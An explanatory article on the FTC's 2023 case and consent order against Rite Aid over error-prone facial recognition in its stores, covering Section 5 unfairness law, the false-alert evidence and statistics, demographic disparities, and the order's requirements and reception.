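# The FTC's Rite Aid facial recognition order and the debate over algorithmic unfairness

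## The case and the law it was brought under

On 19 December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law, sued the drugstore chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition and filed a proposed settlement the same day. For almost eight years, cameras in some Rite Aid stores had compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist, a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. The FTC (2023) alleged that thousands of these alerts were false positives, meaning that the shopper was not the person on the list. Employees who acted on them followed customers around the store, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. The agency alleged that women and Black, Asian and Latino customers were especially likely to be harmed. To settle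 the case, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology in its stores.

Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called the order "groundbreaking" in the agency's announcement, and Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya described it as a baseline for companies that want to keep their algorithms fair. The FTC had no statute on facial recognition to enforce, so it used a general ban on unfair business practices that Congress enacted in 1938. It argued that a company violates this ban by running an error-prone system on the public without reasonable precautions.

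### Section 5 and the test for unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 45) outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The original 1914 Act banned only unfair methods of competition, and Congress added the language on acts and practices in 1938. Congress deliberately left "unfair" undefined. Legislators reasoned in 1914 that any list of forbidden practices would soon be outdated and easy to evade, so they had the Commission work out the meaning case by case, subject to review by the courts.

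In the 1970s the FTC began using that freedom to attack practices as unfair because they offended "public policy". An FTC official, in a later speech on the history of the doctrine, called this a misuse of the power that caused consternation in Congress. In 1980 the Commission answered questions from two senators with a policy statement that focused on injury to consumers, and in 1994 Congress wrote a similar test into Section 5(n). Since then the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid themselves and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

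The FTC's 1980 statement explains each part of the unfairness test. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health and safety. A small harm is enough if it reaches many people, and so is a significant risk of a concrete harm. Emotional harm ordinarily does not count, but the Commission said it might consider it in extreme cases where it could also show tangible injury. That exception is relevant to a case about people wrongly accused of theft. The Commission generally expects shoppers to avoid harm by going elsewhere, and it steps in where a seller obstructs that choice or takes advantage of an obstacle to it. When it weighs harm against benefits, it looks at net effects, including the burdens of its own remedy, such as paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

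A repairman commits an unfair practice if he dismantles a home furnace for "inspection" and refuses to put it back together until the owner signs a service contract. The owner pays for something unwanted, has no practical way out while the furnace lies in pieces, and gets nothing that would make up for it. The 1980 statement cites a 1961 court case with much the same facts. A seller who leaves out complicated technical data about a product makes it harder for buyers to compare, which is an injury of a sort, but may also be able to charge less. If the lower price is worth more to buyers than the missing data, the practice passes the test.

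Subsection (n) gives public policy a smaller role than it had in the 1970s. The Commission may treat established policies as evidence, but they "may not serve as a primary basis" for calling a practice unfair. So the FTC could not base its case against Rite Aid mainly on the policy against racial discrimination in American law. It had to allege an injury to consumers that met the three conditions.

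Deception, the other half of the ban, is a separate charge. A practice is deceptive if it involves a misleading claim or omission that matters to consumers' choices. A practice can be unfair without any misleading statement, as when the repairman with the furnace is frank about his terms. The FTC used both charges against Rite Aid in 2010, alleging that the company's promise to respect customers' privacy was deceptive and that its careless handling of their records was unfair. In the facial recognition case it charged only unfairness, even though it also alleged that Rite Aid did not tell customers about the technology and instructed employees not to reveal it to them or to the media. The FTC might have built a deception charge on that silence, but it based the case on what the system did to people.

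### Rite Aid and the FTC from 2010 to 2023

The 2010 case began with news reports that Rite Aid pharmacies were throwing prescription labels and job applications into open dumpsters. The company, then the country's third-largest pharmacy chain with about 4,900 pharmacies, paid $1 million to the Department of Health and Human Services and settled with the FTC. The FTC's order, which became final in November 2010, required Rite Aid to maintain a comprehensive information security program and have an independent professional audit it every two years for 20 years. The order was therefore in force throughout the facial recognition program.

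That program ran from October 2012 to July 2020, as WHYY, in *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*, reported from the complaint. Rite Aid's customers had little chance to know of it until 28 July 2020, when the news agency Reuters published an investigation that the blog Awesome Capital reproduced as *Rite Aid put facial recognition systems in hundreds of US stores* (2020). Reuters put the number of stores at 200. Its reporters read internal documents, interviewed more than 40 people and visited 75 Rite Aid shops in Manhattan and central Los Angeles, where they found the cameras in 33. Of the 25 shops in poorer areas, 17 had them; of the 40 in wealthier areas, 10 did. (The reporters could not classify the other ten areas.)

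Rite Aid confirmed the existence and breadth of the program to Reuters. It denied that race was a factor, saying it had picked stores based on their theft histories, crime data and site infrastructure. It also said that signs in the stores told customers about the cameras. The reporters found no notice in more than a third of the camera-equipped stores they visited, so both the company's account and the FTC's later allegation that Rite Aid did not inform consumers were only partly accurate.

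Rite Aid and the FTC also give different accounts of why the program ended. Reuters had been in contact with Rite Aid since February 2020. In the week before publication, after Reuters sent its findings, the company said it had stopped using the software. It attributed the decision partly to "a larger industry conversation" about facial recognition and said a new leadership team was reviewing practices across the company. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid stopped only after learning that press coverage was imminent. The order of events is consistent with that allegation, but Rite Aid's motive is an inference that no court has tested.

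The allegation also had a legal use. In late 2023 the FTC was seeking a court injunction against conduct that had ended in July 2020, so it explained why it believed Rite Aid was violating the law or about to do so. A company that had dropped the practice under threat of publicity and still ran pharmacies kept, in the agency's words, the "means, ability, and incentive" to start again.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), the FTC began investigating Rite Aid's compliance with the 2010 order in 2020, and in 2022 it asked how the company made sure that its vendors protected customers' data. Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy on 15 October 2023, partly because of claims over its opioid prescriptions (Fortune, 2023). A bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against the company, but the law exempts government agencies enforcing their regulatory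 powers. The FTC relied on this exemption when it sued two months later in the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania.

### The two counts and the settlement

Both counts in the complaint charge unfairness. In the facial recognition count, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid used the technology in its stores "without taking reasonable steps" to address the risk that false positives would harm consumers. It alleged that over several years the company took too little care in weighing the risks beforehand, testing the software, choosing images for the watchlist, training staff and tracking errors. It did not claim that facial recognition in a shop is unfair in itself, or that a single mistaken alert breaks the law.

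The data security count concerns the 2010 order. Since 2017 Rite Aid had passed personal information to more than 420 outside service providers. The FTC alleged that in many cases the company vetted them by telephone without keeping records, or signed contracts with few or no security requirements. It charged this failure to maintain the required security program as a separate unfair practice.

The Commission voted 3–0 to file the complaint and the proposed order. The three commissioners, Chair Lina Khan, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, were all Democrats, and the other two seats were vacant, so the unanimous vote is poor evidence of how Republican commissioners would have judged the theory behind the case.

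Rite Aid was not fined. Section 5 hardly allowed a fine on the facial recognition count, because it provides civil penalties for breaking an FTC order or rule, or for knowingly engaging in a practice that the Commission has already condemned in a contested case, and Rite Aid's use of the cameras was neither. The government could have sought a penalty for the breach of the 2010 order, since the U.S. Code lets it sue for one for each violation of a final order. The FTC instead pleaded that breach as an unfair practice and asked the court for an injunction.

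Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the charges in the settlement. But in a press statement the same day, it said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, which it described as concerning a pilot program in a limited number of stores. It added that it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began investigating that use. This is compatible with the FTC's account, in which the pressure came from the press. Both sides' descriptions of the program's scale are also defensible, since 200 stores can fairly be called "hundreds," as in the FTC's announcement, but were only about one in twelve of the roughly 2,400 that Rite Aid had in 2020. The word "pilot" is harder to accept, because the program lasted nearly eight years and the director of a research council founded by retailers told Reuters that it was one of the largest in retail, if not the largest.

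This kind of settlement is called a consent order. It binds the company that accepts it without deciding whether the charges are true. Under Section 5, the Commission needs only "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law to issue a complaint. If the company fights, the agency has to prove its facts and defend its reading of the statute, and the company can appeal. Rite Aid settled instead. The FTC's *Decision and Order* rests on "reason to believe"; Rite Aid admitted only the facts that give the agency jurisdiction, and both sides gave up the right to appeal. No judge decided whether the system misidentified thousands of people, or whether carelessness about such errors is an unfair practice.

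The order does not bind other companies in the industry. When the Commission condemns a practice in a contested proceeding, it can seek civil penalties from any other company that engages in the practice knowing it to be unlawful. Section 5 excludes consent orders from this rule under an amendment in the same 1994 act as the unfairness test. A retailer with similar cameras can still learn from the Rite Aid case what the FTC is likely to pursue, and Mayer Brown advised businesses to review their biometric data handling, staff training and vendor contracts. But to act against such a retailer under Section 5, the FTC would have to bring a new case and prove unfairness.

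The settlement needed approval from the bankruptcy court and the district court, where Judge Kelley B. Hodge entered it on 26 February 2024. Rite Aid agreed in the settlement that the FTC could reopen the 2010 case and rewrite the old order. The Commission did so on 5 March 2024 in *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, and the facial recognition ban is the first provision of the new order. The ban therefore runs into 2029, and a breach would expose the company to the civil penalties it avoided in 2023. It is doubtful that the company will survive long enough to breach the ban. Its successor, New Rite Aid, LLC, was in bankruptcy again in 2025, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Jersey has since begun to close those cases through its *Order Granting Debtors' Motion for Final Decree*.

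## How false matches happened and why the FTC called them unfair

Most of what the public knows about how Rite Aid's system worked comes from the FTC's complaint, a detailed account that quotes vendor contracts, internal presentations and customers' letters. But Rite Aid never answered the complaint in court, and most of the figures cover only the last eight months of the program, from December 2019 to July 2020.

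### From enrollment to alert

Store security staff added people to the watchlist, and Rite Aid trained them to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The company enrolled at least tens of thousands of people, some because police had circulated a lookout notice and others because Rite Aid believed they had stolen or tried to steal from a store. Each entry included a picture and, if staff knew them, the person's name, year of birth and alleged behavior. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

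The enrollment photos came from security cameras, the facial recognition cameras and employees' phones, and staff sometimes photographed a driver's license or a video monitor. Rite Aid required even lighting, both ears visible, no glasses and a neutral expression, but staff regularly broke these rules. Its first vendor had warned that an enrollment without good photos "is not useful". One employee told a vendor that most images from the recognition cameras were inadequate because the cameras did not adjust to changes in daylight and much of the crime happened at night, when the pictures were worst.

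A bad photo can make the software match the wrong people as well as miss the right ones, as Patrick Grother (2026) shows in *Face Recognition*. Grother, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, gives an example in which two low-resolution faces of different people get a high similarity score. But *FRTE Demographics*, a NIST web page on its tests, attributes false positives mainly to real resemblance between faces, which also occurs in flawless pictures. Better photos would probably have reduced Rite Aid's errors but not eliminated them.

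Rite Aid used cameras in the stores to try to capture every visitor's face. The software compared each face with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees got a match alert on their phones. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but lets more people on the watchlist go unnoticed, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains. NIST also warns against reading such scores as the probability of a match. A company can learn how reliable a given score is only by testing.

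According to the FTC, Rite Aid never asked its first vendor for accuracy results or measured false positives during its pilot, and it repeated both omissions when it changed vendors. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The second vendor's alerts used the phrase "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion. Software sellers often write such disclaimers, so they are weak evidence that the products were bad, but they left Rite Aid with no assurance from anyone that the products were good. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

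The alert usually showed the enrollment picture, the live picture and an instruction, but no match score, so an employee could not tell a strong match from a borderline one. For most enrollments the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant going up to the person, asking them to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other instructions were to observe the person, escort a pharmacy patient to the counter, or call 911.

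Staff were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct, which made their judgment the last safeguard. Rite Aid's policy called for one or two hours of training, but in nearly all cases the company had no record that employees had received any. The training materials mostly covered how to use the app and add enrollments, and they never explained how to compare two faces. People are bad at comparing strangers' faces, and Grother rates software as far superior to them at this task, especially when they are untrained or in a hurry.

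In one case that Rite Aid investigated, the system matched a Black woman to an enrollment photo that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked her to leave before they realized the mistake. If that alert contained both pictures, as most did, staff could have prevented this by glancing at the phone.

Other checks failed too. Rite Aid told employees to call out the enrolled person's name before asking anyone to leave, but by July 2020 more than half of the enrollments had no name. Employees recorded asking people to leave thousands of times based on nameless enrollments. Even when an alert told them to observe the person or provide customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing.

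Rite Aid also did not learn from its errors. The first vendor's system could not record the outcome of an alert. The second vendor's system let employees mark a "Bad Match", and Rite Aid's policy required them to record an outcome for every alert, but they left about two thirds unresolved. Enrollments that had repeatedly produced bad matches stayed active.

### The evidence of false alerts

Employees marked thousands of alerts as false, but most alerts have no recorded outcome, so the share that were wrong is unknown. The FTC therefore looked for alerts that were unlikely to be right. Over 5,000 came from stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person, which is weak evidence of error because thieves can travel. But more than 2,000 alerts came so soon after a distant store received one for the same enrollment that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

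A single enrolled picture set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle, and employees asked some of the flagged shoppers to leave. An executive complained to a vendor that another picture, which carried an instruction to contact the police, had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day staff uploaded it.

The clearest example is a picture that a store in the Bronx added to the watchlist on 16 May 2020. By July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these, and every time it was "Bad Match". The picture accounted for nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in that period, which the company could have avoided by deleting it. That share implies a total of a little over 20,000 alerts. The watchlist held tens of thousands of enrollments, so the average was at most about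 one alert per enrollment, and this picture produced roughly a thousand times as many.

### Why small error rates produce many false alerts

A system that rarely errs in any one comparison can still be wrong in most of its alerts, because it compares every shopper with everyone on the list. Grother gives the standard formula. If *p* is the chance that the software takes one stranger for another in a single comparison, and *N* is the number of people on the list, the chance that an innocent shopper sets off a false alert is

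1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

which is close to *N* × *p* when that product is small.

In a hypothetical store, the system has 20,000 enrollments and 2,000 shoppers visit each day. If each comparison has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match, each shopper has about a 2% chance of setting off a false alert, which makes about 40 false alerts a day. If two enrolled people also visit each day and the system catches 90% of such people, it adds an average of 1.8 correct alerts a day. Only about 4% of alerts would then be correct, so an employee who trusted every alert would usually confront the wrong person.

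The Bronx figures imply that each Rite Aid store had between one and three alerts a day, not the 40 in the example. The real system must therefore have compared fewer faces than the example assumes or made fewer errors per comparison. How many of its alerts were right also depends on how often enrolled people came in, which is unknown.

At a fixed threshold, twice as many enrollments produce about twice as many false alerts, so Rite Aid would have raised its error rate by pressing staff for enrollments and keeping them indefinitely, even if every photo had been good. However, NIST notes that a significant minority of algorithms do not follow the formula, and the FTC did not report which kind Rite Aid's vendors supplied. The formula also assumes that all enrollments are equally likely to produce false alerts, which was plainly not true of the Bronx picture.

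Differences between groups grow in the same way. If the false match rate in the example is ten times higher for one group, the system wrongly flags innocent members of that group on about 18% of their visits, compared with 2% for other shoppers. The 18% figure assumes that the higher rate applies to every picture on the list. In practice, people are mostly mistaken for others of the same sex and origin, so if the group made up half of the list, the figure would be nearer 10%.

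### Two sources of unequal harm

The FTC's claim that women and customers of color were especially likely to be harmed rests on two separate points, one better supported by evidence than the other.

Rite Aid used facial recognition disproportionately in areas where White people were not the largest group. About 80% of its stores were in plurality-White areas, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in plurality non-White areas. For a chain of 2,400 stores with the technology in 200, that means about 120 of 480 stores in plurality non-White areas had it, or one in four, compared with about 80 of 1,920 in plurality-White areas, or one in 24. A store in a plurality non-White area was roughly six times as likely to have it. Even if the software had been equally accurate for every group, customers in those areas would have faced more of its false alerts.

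The FTC alleged only that Rite Aid gave priority to "urban" stores and stores near public transportation without considering whom this would affect, and the figures do not establish a motive.

The other source is accuracy, for which the evidence is indirect because the FTC did not measure error rates by race or sex. It found that alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian areas than in plurality-White areas, and for enrollments with typically feminine names than for those with masculine ones. It also said that low-scoring alerts were more often false. It is reasonable to infer that the system was less accurate for Black and Asian shoppers and for women, but a store's neighborhood is a rough guide to a shopper's race, and most enrollments had no name to classify. The agency also alleged that the system was especially likely to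 misidentify Latino customers, but for them it offered placement figures and no data on scores.

The FTC's press release went further, saying the technology was "more likely to generate false positives" in plurality-Black and Asian communities. Others have repeated this claim, including the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. It may well be true, but the FTC could hardly have shown it directly, because Rite Aid had not kept the records needed to calculate a false positive rate.

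Tests of other systems make the inference more plausible. In December 2019 NIST published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers. When the software compared one photo with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for White ones, depending on the algorithm. In searches of a whole database, like those Rite Aid's system ran, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women. Some algorithms had no such gap, and those with the most equal rates across groups were also among the most accurate. Rite Aid's program had already been running for seven years when the study came out. The study is therefore weak evidence of what the company should have known at the start, but it could have prompted a check in the program's last seven months.

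In its December 2025 summary, NIST describes the leading algorithms as very accurate and increasingly tolerant of poor images, but finds that they generally still make more false matches for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young. The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. With one, East Asian women set off false positives about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, while with another, no group's rate was more than about three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the larger gap comes from NIST's test database, which holds over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women. In June 2026, Grother reported that false match rates vary by group for most algorithms submitted to NIST.

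These results suggest that camera placement and differences in accuracy between groups compounded each other, though they cannot establish how Rite Aid's two products performed. According to NIST, such differences grow when the affected group is well represented both on the watchlist and among the people scanned. Rite Aid put its cameras mostly in plurality non-White areas, and staff at those stores submitted some of their own customers for the watchlist.

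### The charge against the unfairness test

Count I, the facial recognition charge, is about the precautions Rite Aid failed to take. To win on this charge in court, the FTC would have had to prove each part of the unfairness test.

The FTC had plenty of evidence of injury. Employees accused shoppers in front of family and coworkers and made some leave without their medicines. In one store, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and her mother missed work because the child was so distraught. Much of the harm was humiliation, which the Commission's own policy ordinarily discounts, but a search, a missed prescription and lost work are tangible, as is the risk of arrest. The FTC alleged only the risk of arrest, but that risk was real. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States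 tied to mistaken face matches. The FTC's evidence was weaker on scale, because it cited "numerous instances" without counting the people whom staff wrongly confronted.

Rite Aid could also have argued that its carelessness did not cause the injuries, since even a well-run system makes some mistakes. The Bronx picture is good evidence against that argument, because staff had marked it as a bad match every time they recorded an outcome, and removing it required no technical skill.

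Unequal harm enters the analysis at this stage, as part of the injury. Count I does not mention race or sex, although the FTC's business blog paraphrased it as concerning harm to "especially women consumers and consumers of color". A judge who found the evidence on confidence scores too weak could still have held that Rite Aid acted unfairly toward everyone its staff wrongly accused.

The FTC asserted only briefly that consumers could not avoid the harm, but the facts support it well. Shoppers who did not know about the system could not avoid it. Even in the stores that had signs, customers could not have learned from a notice about cameras that they resembled someone on a list, or how often the software was wrong. Those with a prescription waiting also could not easily go elsewhere.

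The weighing of benefits is the least developed part of the complaint, a single sentence stating that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the harms. The FTC did not estimate how many thefts the system prevented, or what less theft might mean for prices and for the safety of staff and customers. It could more easily leave this out because it objected to the missing precautions, not to facial recognition itself. The relevant benefits are therefore those of going without precautions, mainly the money Rite Aid saved on testing and training. Some precautions are easy to justify on that basis, since deleting a picture that keeps matching strangers costs almost nothing. A higher match threshold is a harder case because it would have spared innocent shoppers but missed more actual thieves. The FTC would probably have had to quantify that tradeoff if Rite Aid had fought the case.

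## What the order requires and whether it is a baseline

Because Rite Aid settled, the FTC did not have to prove in court which precautions were worth their cost, and it wrote the ones it wanted into the order. The final order has 18 provisions. The first six cover biometric surveillance, and most of the others cover data security and reporting. The order runs for 20 years, to March 2044, and the 20 years generally restart if the FTC sues over a violation.

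### The ban and the deletions

Provision I bars Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition in any store or pharmacy, or on any online retail platform. This includes use "through an intermediary", so the company cannot avoid the ban by hiring a contractor. The ban also covers software that draws other conclusions from a face, such as whether a shopper will steal.

The ban applies only to systems with a security or surveillance purpose, such as catching thieves, tracking shoppers without their consent or controlling access to a place. It does not cover ordinary security cameras that don't feed such systems, or employee log-ins and medical uses to which the person has consented. A website that lets customers try on glasses virtually would probably also fall outside it.

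Provision II gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete every customer photo and video from the program, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". The company had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. Within 60 days it also had to find everyone else who had received the material, tell them to delete it, and send them the complaint and the order. Government bodies were exempt, so the police could keep copies that Rite Aid had given them.

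Lawyers call the forced deletion of models "disgorgement". The rationale, according to Winters (2024) in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, is that a business should not keep profiting from models it built with illegally obtained data. The FTC has used the remedy in other cases, including its settlement with the data broker X-Mode, which required the company to delete location data and products made from it. Unlike the Rite Aid order, that settlement let the company keep data if people consented or if it made the data anonymous or non-sensitive.

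The rationale fits this case imperfectly. The FTC charged Rite Aid with using pictures carelessly, not with collecting them illegally. The company had also bought its software from vendors, so it may have had few models of its own to delete. The provision mattered more for the watchlist. Rite Aid had to destroy tens of thousands of pictures, so it could not reuse the old list if it resumed facial recognition in 2029.

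### The monitoring program

Provision III sets conditions for any automated biometric system that Rite Aid uses for security or surveillance, including systems that recognize voices, fingerprints or a person's walk. Rite Aid has to set up the required program only if it wants to use such a system. Until 2029, Provision I bans systems that analyze faces, so Provision III applies only to other biometric systems. From then on, it would cover facial recognition too.

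Before switching a system on, and every year afterwards, Rite Aid must write a risk assessment. The assessment must cover what happens to people when the system is wrong, what data the developers trained it on, the racial makeup of the areas around the stores, and whether shoppers can avoid the system and still use the store. Rite Aid must also test the system before launch and at least once a year, with volunteers and under conditions close to those in its stores. Testers must check results against independent evidence, such as an identity card, and work out how often the system is wrong. They must also measure any statistically significant difference in error rates by race, ethnicity, sex, gender, age or disability, "alone or in combination".

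Measuring such differences takes a large test. To tell a 2% false alert rate from a 4% one by the usual statistical standards, a company needs about 1,100 volunteers in each group. Looking at combinations such as Black women adds more groups. The order sets no sample size, so a company could run a small test, find no significant difference and appear to comply, although the FTC could object that the test was not scientifically sound.

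The order's day-to-day duties closely match the failures alleged in the complaint. Rite Aid must have a reasonable basis for each enrollment and written standards for picture quality. It must train staff yearly, including on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. It must also review the watchlist at least once a month and remove pictures that have produced two or more wrong outputs, fall below the quality standard, have passed their deletion date or were enrolled without a proper basis.

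The order bars Rite Aid from launching or continuing to use a system without sound scientific evidence that its outputs are "likely to be accurate". It sets no numerical threshold, and whether a system qualifies may depend on what counts as an output. In the hypothetical store with a one-in-a-million error rate, about 4% of match alerts are correct, but about 98% of outputs are correct if the absence of an alert for a shopper also counts as an output. The order's definitions give this more lenient reading some support, since they list false negatives among inaccurate outputs. In the complaint, however, the FTC faulted Rite Aid for having no good reason to think that "any given match alert was likely to be accurate". If that is the standard, even systems with very low error rates could fail it.

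The company must also stop using a system if it has reason to believe that errors put people at risk of substantial injury, discrimination, stigma or severe emotional distress, and it has not promptly and substantially removed that risk. This is stricter than the unfairness test, under which emotional harm ordinarily does not count and benefits can outweigh an injury. Rite Aid's agreement to these terms in a settlement does not mean that Section 5 requires them of every company.

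### Notices, deadlines and outside checks

Under Provision IV, Rite Aid must give written notice to each person it adds to a watchlist, stating the reason, how long it will keep the picture, and how to get a copy and complain. If staff act on an alert in a way that could harm someone, Rite Aid must also give that person written notice, no later than when staff act. Rite Aid may skip these notices for safety reasons or because of the nature of the incident. The provision has no exception for people whose names Rite Aid does not know, although more than half of its old enrollments had no name. Read strictly, the rule would have kept many of those people off the watchlist unless staff handed them a notice on the spot.

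Rite Aid has seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to investigate and tell the customer whether the alert was wrong. A shopper thrown out by mistake could therefore wait 37 days for an answer.

Provision V requires a deletion schedule for each type of biometric data. The company must delete the data within five years, or sooner if it no longer needs it, unless the law requires longer storage or the person consents to it. Provision VI requires notices in every store and on every website that uses a biometric system. They must list the data collected, the system's outputs, the actions staff may take and when the data will be deleted. The notices must be "difficult to miss" and appear in English, Spanish and any other language the store uses on its signs. In its advice to businesses, the FTC adds that customers must be able to read the notices in time to avoid having their data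 collected.

The order is weaker on outside checks. Every two years an independent professional has to assess Rite Aid's data security, but not its biometric monitoring program. Rite Aid would assess that program itself, and its chief executive would certify compliance each year, though the FTC can demand records, interview willing employees and send in staff posing as customers. In *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, praised the order for its independent assessments, but the order requires them only for data security.

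### The Bronx picture under these rules

Testing before launch would not have caught the Bronx enrollment, which generated more than 1,000 alerts, because a test measures the system as a whole and staff added this photo later. The quality standard might have caught it, but the FTC did not describe the photo, so it is unclear.

The order's monthly review would have caught this picture. Staff marked only about 30 of its alerts as bad matches, but two are enough for removal. Staff uploaded the picture in mid-May 2020, so a review would have removed it by mid-June. If the alerts came at an even pace, several hundred would still have gone out by then. The order allows at most a month between reviews, and a company that automatically suspended pictures after a second bad match would send far fewer of these alerts.

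The rule would have helped more with a picture that a store in Norfolk, Virginia, enrolled in November 2019. Employees reported over 100 bad matches for it, yet it was still producing alerts up to July 2020, mostly around Detroit, New York and Philadelphia. In several cases staff barred people from stores because of these alerts.

Removing a picture after two errors could be severe for a large chain. Suppose 200 stores with 2,000 shoppers a day each share one watchlist, and the error rate is again one in a million. Every picture would then produce two false alerts in about five days, and if staff recorded them, the monthly review would remove the whole list. Rite Aid's pictures averaged at most about one alert each in the weeks of the Bronx alerts, so the rule would have removed the worst pictures and kept most others.

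All this depends on employees recording errors, which they mostly failed to do under Rite Aid's own policy. The order requires the company to document "any" determination that an output was wrong, but it does not clearly require anyone to determine whether outputs are wrong. The main change is that a company that neglects its duties under an FTC order risks civil penalties.

### Bedoya's baseline

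In a statement on the settlement, Bedoya called the order "a baseline for what a comprehensive algorithmic fairness program should look like". The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* reported that Bedoya also urged companies to consider carefully how and when they enroll people in automated systems that can injure them. Bedoya warned that future violators should be ready to accept an independent assessor. That would go beyond Rite Aid's own order, which suggests that Bedoya meant "baseline" literally, as a minimum.

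Bedoya placed the case in "a much broader trend of algorithmic unfairness" and gave résumé screening, advertising platforms and pricing models as other examples. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, therefore read the order as guidance on hiring, advertising and pricing as well as surveillance. But the order's fairness duties apply only to biometric systems, and it was one commissioner's view that the same ideas should extend further.

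Many of the order's duties could apply to systems that don't use biometrics. An employer that screens résumés with software could write a risk assessment, test the software under realistic conditions, require vendors to provide the information it needs, train recruiters and answer complaints. Some employers already have to do part of this because New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits and notices for automated hiring tools, as the law firm Cooley points out. Checks on cameras and image quality have no obvious equivalent in hiring. The monthly watchlist review could apply to a company that keeps a list of suspected fraudsters, but hardly to one that uses algorithms to set prices.

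The notion of an inaccurate output is the hardest to apply to other systems. A match alert is right or wrong, and checking an identity card can show which. An employer rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Accurate predictions can also disadvantage a group. An advertising platform may show a job advertisement to fewer women because it correctly predicts that men are more likely to click on it, and a pricing model may charge one group more because it correctly estimates what people in that group will pay.

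The advertising platform and the pricing model could pass the order's accuracy tests. Even the order's duty to stop using a system because of discrimination applies only when inaccurate outputs cause the discrimination. To find the harm in these cases, a company would have to compare outcomes between groups to look for disparate impact, which is a practice's heavier effect on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Testing for disparate impact is a larger and more disputed task than counting false matches.

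The order's notice requirements also suit some settings better than others. An employer can tell an applicant that software contributed to a rejection, but a platform cannot usefully notify everyone who did not see an advertisement. In August 2026, the FTC proposed warning companies that failing to disclose their use of personal data to set prices could violate Section 5, according to Hong (2026) in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'*. The proposal resembles the public notices in Provision VI more than the bias testing in Provision III.

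### Reactions from advocates, Rite Aid and lawyers

EPIC's litigation director, John Davisson, called the case "groundbreaking" and stressed that "Rite Aid isn't alone". He said businesses routinely screen customers with unproven tools, often in secret. EPIC did not say how many businesses do this. It supported the deletion of algorithms, but the order falls short of EPIC's position that governments should ban facial recognition.

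The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that Rite Aid's program would have been wrong even with perfect accuracy, because a shop that scans everyone who enters assumes that everyone is guilty. The order does not resolve this objection, because Provision III would let Rite Aid scan every shopper with a well-tested system after 2029. The company would have to assess whether shoppers could avoid the system, but it would not have to give them a way to do so.

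EFF wants laws that require opt-in consent before a company scans a face. This would effectively ban facial recognition watchlists, because few shoplifters would consent and the software has to scan a person's face to check whether they are on the list. In Axios's *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban*, Joy Buolamwini, an AI researcher who has studied racial bias in facial recognition, called the case an "urgent reminder" that the United States has no sweeping privacy law.

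Rite Aid accepted the remedy even though it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. Accepting it was probably a small burden, since the company no longer used the technology. In its statement, Rite Aid promised to "enhance and formalize" its information security program, the part of the order that applied to its business immediately.

Business lawyers mostly treated the order as a compliance guide. Hogan Lovells, in *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC'S Rite Aid settlement*, presented it as an example for companies that use AI to watch consumers, a reading close to the order's text. Cooley called it a "roadmap" for automated decisions generally. It advised companies to list their algorithms, screen them for bias, retrain or suspend the biased ones, train staff and supervise contractors. Cooley's summary of the order includes individual notices and complaint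 procedures, but its checklist omits them. A company that followed only the checklist might have fairer software but still give a wrongly accused shopper no way to challenge an alert.

### Rite Aid's closure and facial recognition in shops since

Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy a second time in May 2025 and closed its last 89 stores in early October, as Bacon (2025) reported in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*. It had run stores under the new order for about 19 months, and the five-year ban was still in force when the last ones closed. So Rite Aid never had to show that a face-matching system could meet Provision III, and the FTC never had to decide how accurate such a system must be. The deletion deadlines, by contrast, fell in the spring of 2024, while the company was still operating.

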